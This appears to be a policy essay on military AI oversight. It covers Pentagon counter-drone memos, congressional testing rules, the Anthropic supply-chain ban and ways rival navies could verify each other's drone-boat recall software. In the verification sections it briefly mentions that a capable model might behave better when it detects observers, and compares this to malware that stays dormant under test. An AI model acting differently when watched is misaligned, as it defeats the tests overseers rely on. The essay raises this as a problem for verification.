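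The strongest official argument for speed concerns drones over American bases. A base commander who waits months for permission to use a jammer is exposed throughout. In a memo of September 28, 2026, Hegseth told officials to treat delays in counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a revised version of November 5, he told them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

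Much of the memo is good administration. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval step needs an owner, a deadline and someone a commander can appeal to. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. If they do not answer within 30 days, the commander's request goes to the secretary's front office. The department's release, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

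Officials are right to count delay as a risk, provided that they weigh it in the same calculation as the risk of fielding a faulty system. Suppose a base expects a damaging drone attack every 100 days, and a new defence would stop half of them. A 30-day review would then let through an expected 30/100 × 0.5 = 0.15 attacks that the defence would have stopped. Suppose also that one in ten such defences has a fault that would soon bring down a friendly helicopter, and that the review would find it. Skipping the review would then lose an expected 0.1 helicopters. If an attack and the loss of a helicopter are equally bad, the commander should skip the 30-day review. But a ten-day review that finds the same fault would let through only 0.05 attacks, which is better than either skipping the review or taking 30 days.

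The memo's weakness is that it puts most of the paperwork on officials who refuse requests. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, but the published summaries mention no matching duty for an official who approves a system that later fails. Over time, officials will learn to approve requests. The department could correct this by requiring the same signature for both decisions, with the test results attached.

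The argument is also weaker for targeting than for jammers. Delaying a jammer leaves a known threat to a base unanswered, but staff waiting for a targeting aid can still choose targets with their old tools, only more slowly. The Minab strike showed that going faster can remove the time to check those choices. A commander may still need the speed, but should have to say which attack or loss it would prevent.

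### What Congress has required and what it is considering

The fiscal 2026 defence act already requires the department to set up a team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models, to write a department-wide framework for assessing them by June 2027, and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A separate section requires a security policy covering threats such as tampering and injected instructions. These deadlines are long compared with the 30-day rule, so the department could replace a language model several times before the framework applies to it.

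The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the senior review of autonomous weapons into law for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text, which the committee finished on June 10. The text would require human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an engagement, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set testing criteria, create a repository for incidents and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

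Putting the review into law would be the biggest change, because the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it and the deputy secretary could waive it only if the statute allowed. The records would also help investigators, provided that the law covers targeting aids as well as weapons. The testing duty looks less secure. The text would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that systems work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request in the same year would cut its funding by about two-thirds.

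The House committee's weaker version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but it would leave the decisions to the department. In practice, it would add little to the revision already ordered in Memorandum 11.

Several Democrats introduced separate bills in the weeks before the Senate committee voted. The committee drew mostly on one from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and took substantial parts of another from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senator Kristen Gillibrand's June 2 bill would ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as launching them, but the committee left out the targeting ban. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff also offered proposals. Liang notes that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' bills.

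The next table compares the main rules and the two committee texts, as Liang describes them, with the three measures this reference covers.

| Rule | Independent audit | Simulated breakdown | Contingency plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, only reviews inside the department | No, though tests must be realistic | Only in part, through fail-safe design |
| Memorandum 11 | No | No, though it allows joint red-team exercises with companies | No |
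| Senate committee text | No, DOT&E would do the checking | No | Only in part, through fail-safes and manual control |
| House committee text on autonomy | No | No | No |

A fail-safe stops the weapon or hands over control of it, but a headquarters still needs to know how many targets its staff can handle afterwards. Congress could require this in a short clause that bars funding for fielding any AI system that selects or recommends targets until an official outside the programme has certified three things: that independent auditors have retested its repairs, that its users have passed a drill within the past year that simulated its failure, and that its contingency plan includes a measured rate at which staff can process targets by hand. Any waiver would expire after 180 days, and the defence committees would have to be told of it within a week.

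Such a certificate could become a formality, as many have. Requiring the supporting numbers, such as how long a staff took to notice the fault, would make an empty certificate easier to spot. The clause would also delay some useful systems, so Congress might exempt defences against incoming missiles and drones, where waiting is most dangerous.

None of this is close to certain. Negotiators were still working on a final defence bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Legal 500 expects large changes in the leadership of the defence committees in the next Congress.

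Congress may also find it harder to get evidence from suppliers. On November 20, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that either the White House or the agency considers privileged, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). If a committee asked a company for its records of a targeting model's errors, the department could decide what the committee sees. A reporting duty written into statute would be harder to block than a letter from a committee chair.

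### Anthropic and the limits a supplier can set

If the government does not bind itself, a supplier might try to bind it by contract. Anthropic tried this and so far has mostly failed.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first developer of advanced models to put them on classified government networks. It would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January strategy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to accept this term, and on February 27, 2026, the administration announced that it would remove the company from its supply chain.

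Hegseth issued the formal decision on March 3. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that he found a "significant supply chain risk" and no less intrusive way to deal with it. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. The ban does not cover the whole federal government.

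#### The two sides' arguments

The Pentagon argues that control should rest with elected leaders and the commanders under them, because they answer for military operations and a company does not. If a supplier can train a model to refuse certain tasks, it could in effect overrule a lawful order, perhaps in the middle of a battle. The department also feared that Anthropic might change Claude to prevent work that the department believed its contract allowed.

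Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's right to make operational decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company's lawyers argue that the government punished it for saying so publicly, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

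Both sides have a point. A staff should not discover during an attack that its software will not do a job the staff has trained for. But a manufacturer that says its product is unsafe for a certain use is warning the buyer about a hazard, as an aircraft maker does when it publishes a maximum speed. The usual response to such a warning is to test it. The two sides could have agreed on a failure limit and an independent tester, although that would not have resolved their disagreement over surveillance, which is about rights rather than reliability.

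#### Two courts, two laws

The government had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27, a federal district court in California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Enforcing the terms of a contract in good faith did not fit that definition. The judge also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, as the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

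On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The judges wrote that they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and did not disagree with the California ruling, but that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

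In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The ban stands unless that court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

#### What is left to a supplier

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The secretary would still have to find that removing a supplier was necessary and that nothing milder would work. But a company that wants to keep its military business now has good reason to ask before it builds in any restriction.

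A supplier could rely on a contract term instead of training, but it could seldom check compliance on a classified network. Memorandum 11 also requires the agencies to end contracts with companies that persistently resist the government's terms. The supplier's remaining option is to refuse to sell. Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of uses it objected to and lost it the contract, but it did not stop the Pentagon from buying other companies' models for the same work.

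OpenAI's agreement leaves the company in control of the safety software around its models, which suggests that some limits can survive if the customer accepts them in advance. This arrangement seems compatible with Memorandum 11 as long as the government knows about the software and approves changes to it. But the government can also withdraw its approval, so these limits last only while both sides want them.

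Even if a supplier won in court, its own limits would be a poor substitute for a public rule. A company can drop its limits when it needs the revenue, and voters cannot remove its managers. Nguyen observes that the dispute left open who has the authority to set the limits, and argues that Congress should write the main limits and checks into law. Horowitz asks how the country gains from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. A statute could also reduce that loss, because a supplier would have less reason to insist on its own limits if it trusted the law to keep unreliable models out of weapons.

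## Checking another country's military AI

Rival states can inspect only what the other agrees to show. Congress can withhold money from a programme that refuses an audit, but no authority has similar power over both states. Each has good reason to show little, because the evidence is useful to an enemy. A foreign inspector who saw the parameters, training data and logs that a domestic security auditor needs could learn which objects the model overlooks.

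Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats and agree that every boat must break off an attack within ten seconds of a recall order. Each navy can test its own boats, but it also needs a way to check whether the other's boats can meet that limit.

### Counting warheads through a canister

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem for missiles. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union wanted to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that the canister might conceal an SS-20.

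The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors told SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases to set a benchmark, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. On later visits, inspectors measured the outside of each canister. If the reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If not, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings showed, the inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened.

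This method showed the number of warheads while revealing little about their design. Both sides could also trust the detector. Under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, the inspected country could examine the detector before its use, and the inspectors could then confirm that it still worked, according to the US State Department's *Annex 15 to the Inspection Protocol START Treaty*.

Even this system depended on the inspected country's consent. The treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a new banned missile, Russia refused to let American inspectors look at it, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

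### Why software is harder to inspect

A drone boat's recall software emits nothing that an inspector could measure from the quay. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, give this problem as one reason AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research. They say inspectors have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard, and that AI offers no equivalent. Some researchers try to work out a model's behaviour from its parameters, but they cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Help Net Security's summary of the paper, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, compares the task to catching malware that stays inactive when it detects a test.

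Software is also easy to copy and change. Suppose five of a navy's 100 boats carry a secret version that ignores recall orders, and inspectors can reliably read which version is on any boat they check. If they checked ten boats at random, they would have a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 45. The navy could also load the secret version onto all 100 boats as soon as the inspectors left. A missile base could not replace its missiles nearly as quickly, which is why 20 short-notice inspections a year were useful under the INF Treaty.

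States and companies have resisted inspection even where there was something to measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections to on-site visits delayed arms agreements during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and other ways of monitoring from outside the country. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

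That convention still has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz treat it as a warning for AI because biology, like AI, involves many private companies, widely available research, and technology with both civilian and military uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

### Shared files and monitored computers

Fujimoto and Benz propose that states first agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit and how to measure them. The states would then decide which parts of a system to open to inspection, such as its parameters, code, training data and logs, with protections for secrets. Humans should stay in control until the states have accepted common definitions.

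The proposal's other main part is to monitor the computing power each country uses to develop military AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. Limiting this to military systems would spare civilian research. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military AI than in AI generally, and call for experiments to test this.

This proposal may not work. A small image recogniser on a drone uses little computing power, but its mistakes can still kill the wrong person. Armed forces, including the Pentagon, also buy models that companies have trained in commercial data centres, so a monitor on military computers would miss most of the training. Extending the monitor to those data centres would bring back the intrusion that the proposal tries to avoid.

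Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI would be no worse than those states managed in nuclear arms control. He recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that states can close its gaps quickly if they later find the political will. His argument mainly concerns AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, so it applies much better to large language models than to the software on a drone boat.

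Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that each country should want its enemy's weapons to stay under human control. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not follow the procedure for notifying his leaders of an attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The United States was safer because the Soviet Union had a person in that job, although no treaty required one.

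### What each method would prove

The two navies could choose from at least five methods, which provide very different kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it could show about the boats | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of testing practice | What the other navy says it does | Whether the statement is true |
| Observed demonstration | That the boats on show obeyed recall orders that day | Other boats, later versions and other conditions |
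| Cryptographic proof | That a stated model produced a given output from a given input | Whether the output was right, and whether other models are in use |
| Hardware monitoring | How much computing a declared site used, or which software a chip loaded | Undeclared sites, and how the software behaves |
| Incident hotline | Nothing about the software before a failure | Whether the caller is telling the truth |

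Declarations are the easiest method, and they are more useful when specific. A navy that declares it ran 299 recall trials without a failure risks embarrassment if a leaked report or an accident contradicts the claim, whereas almost nothing could contradict a declaration that it tests rigorously.

A demonstration is probably the best check on the recall rule, because a visiting navy can see a boat turn away without reading its code. If the visitors choose when to send 30 recall orders and the boats obey every one, the failure rate is probably below 10% in those conditions. The host might refuse to hold the test under heavy jamming, since that would show an enemy how much jamming the boats can withstand. The visitors would also need some assurance that the boats in the test run the same software as the rest.

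Cryptographic proof could help with that. The navy would first publish a fingerprint of its model, made with the kind of hash function that can protect logs from tampering. For a chosen decision, its computers would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets an outsider confirm that the model with that fingerprint produced that output from a stated input, without seeing the model's parameters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind do not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. Producing the proof also takes far more computing than producing the output, so proving a sample of decisions after a patrol would be more realistic than proving every decision during it.

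Hardware monitoring works best at large sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers large AI data centres fairly easy to verify, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes a more intrusive option, in which hardware automatically alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code. On a drone boat, a chip could sign a record of the software it had loaded. But neither navy would want its weapons to carry a component that the other had helped to design, even if both could examine it as they did the START detector.

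Countries cannot detect all military AI by monitoring chips. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that hardware controls are not enough to prevent misuse, because algorithms are improving and models are freely available. A country could also adapt an existing model using much less computing power than was needed to train it.

States could add a right to inspect military sites at short notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production facilities as highly feasible within two to four years, but calls political will and the loss of privacy large barriers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such "challenge inspections", though no state has ever used one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. *Governing dual-use technologies* nonetheless says that the power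 to hold them plays a crucial role in the convention's effectiveness. A right to inspect can deter cheating even if it is never used, but it is hard to tell whether states have held no inspections because cheating was deterred or because they were reluctant to accuse another government.

#### After a failure

A hotline lets governments talk after a boat fires when it should not have. Fujimoto and Benz cite the policy researcher Chris Meserole, who argues that an AI accident that looks like an attack would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate. Governments usually settle a misunderstanding by exchanging evidence until both accept the same explanation, but a government may be unable to explain what went wrong with its learned model or promise that it won't happen again. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want states to set up channels for these conversations before deploying autonomous weapons.

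When one navy calls another to say that a software fault caused an incident, it should also offer something the other side can observe, because the fault itself is impossible to check in an hour. For example, the caller could say that it has recalled every boat of that type and that they will be in port by noon, which the other navy can check with a satellite or a patrol aircraft. The two navies could rehearse such a call, including who may reveal which part of a log.

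### Which model ran, and whether it is safe

Proving which model ran does not show that the model is safe. In the Minab strike, a perfect cryptographic proof could have shown that the approved version of Maven ran as designed, but the target record would still have been wrong.

The proof connects test results to the system in service. Suppose both navies watch a model complete 299 recall trials without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below 1% in those conditions. If a later proof shows that the same model was running on patrol, the trials are relevant evidence about that patrol. Without that proof, the boats on patrol might have been running a different model. The trials are still needed, because the proof only identifies the model and doesn't show how it behaves.

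Even the two together leave gaps. The input could be false, conditions in the strait could differ from those in the trials, and a capable model might behave better when it detects observers. The fingerprint also changes with every update, including one that repairs a dangerous fault. The navies would have to agree on how soon to repeat the trials after an update, and whether a boat may patrol in the meantime.

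### What states have promised about failure

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at a conference on responsible military AI in The Hague. The State Department called it a set of "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. According to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 54 states had endorsed it by March 2024 and were planning three working groups.

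AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) covers all military AI, including decision-support systems. It calls for appropriate safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. It sets no time limit for doing so and requires no proof that deactivation works. It also doesn't specify what a force should do once the system is off, which a contingency plan has to settle.

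Under the declaration, endorsing states should make their systems auditable by their own "relevant defense personnel" and release "appropriate information" about how they apply it. Each state decides what information is appropriate, and none gains a right to inspect another. A second conference on responsible military AI, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that was also non-binding and gave states no inspection rights.

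Talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could produce something stronger, though only for lethal autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 member states and restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, said states should ensure they can deactivate these weapons in a timely manner, or build in self-destruction or self-deactivation. It also called for realistic testing and required each state to have a way of investigating incidents that might have broken the laws of war. Its only provision for sharing information encouraged states to voluntarily exchange their practices for legal reviews.

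The expert group's final report, adopted in September 2026, dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia and the United States insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had argued in August that these requirements helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The weaker text affects verification because, without traceability, investigators may be unable to establish why a weapon selected its target, even in their own country.

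Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on November 21 the member states gave an expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The decision does not create any inspections. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president told reporters that it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

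### Who wants binding rules, and who resists

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules by September, 70 of them members of the convention. Austria argued that different national interpretations could undermine international law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September meeting. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reports that Brazil, Ireland and several African states want safeguards that ensure meaningful human control. The laws of war protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the Red Cross doubts that a machine can recognise them.

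Some governments take positions between the two camps. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that mixes binding and political commitments. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that left open whether the rules would be binding, according to Cyprus Mail's *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026). China supported further development of rules and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

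The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. It also supports voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, to build confidence. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India worried that new rules might stigmatise the technology or impede legitimate research.

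Türkiye went furthest in resisting inspection. A separate United Nations transcript records its view that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data. That position would rule out much of what Fujimoto and Benz propose but still allow demonstrations and hotlines.

In 2021, ABC News' *Nations renew talks on 'killer robots' as deal hopes narrow* reported that some powers also resisted because they feared their enemies would develop such weapons while they held back. This fear is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can check, but it is also a reason to work on verification, which the resisting states have done little to promote in Geneva. The claim that existing law is sufficient does not answer this fear, because that law gives the two navies no way to check whether each other's boats obey a recall order.

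The convention works by consensus, so one determined state can block a binding protocol. Members agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, but supporters of a landmine ban had to negotiate their treaty elsewhere. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the United States never ratified the landmine treaty, yet over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly influence countries that refuse to join, but they would not have to admit its inspectors.
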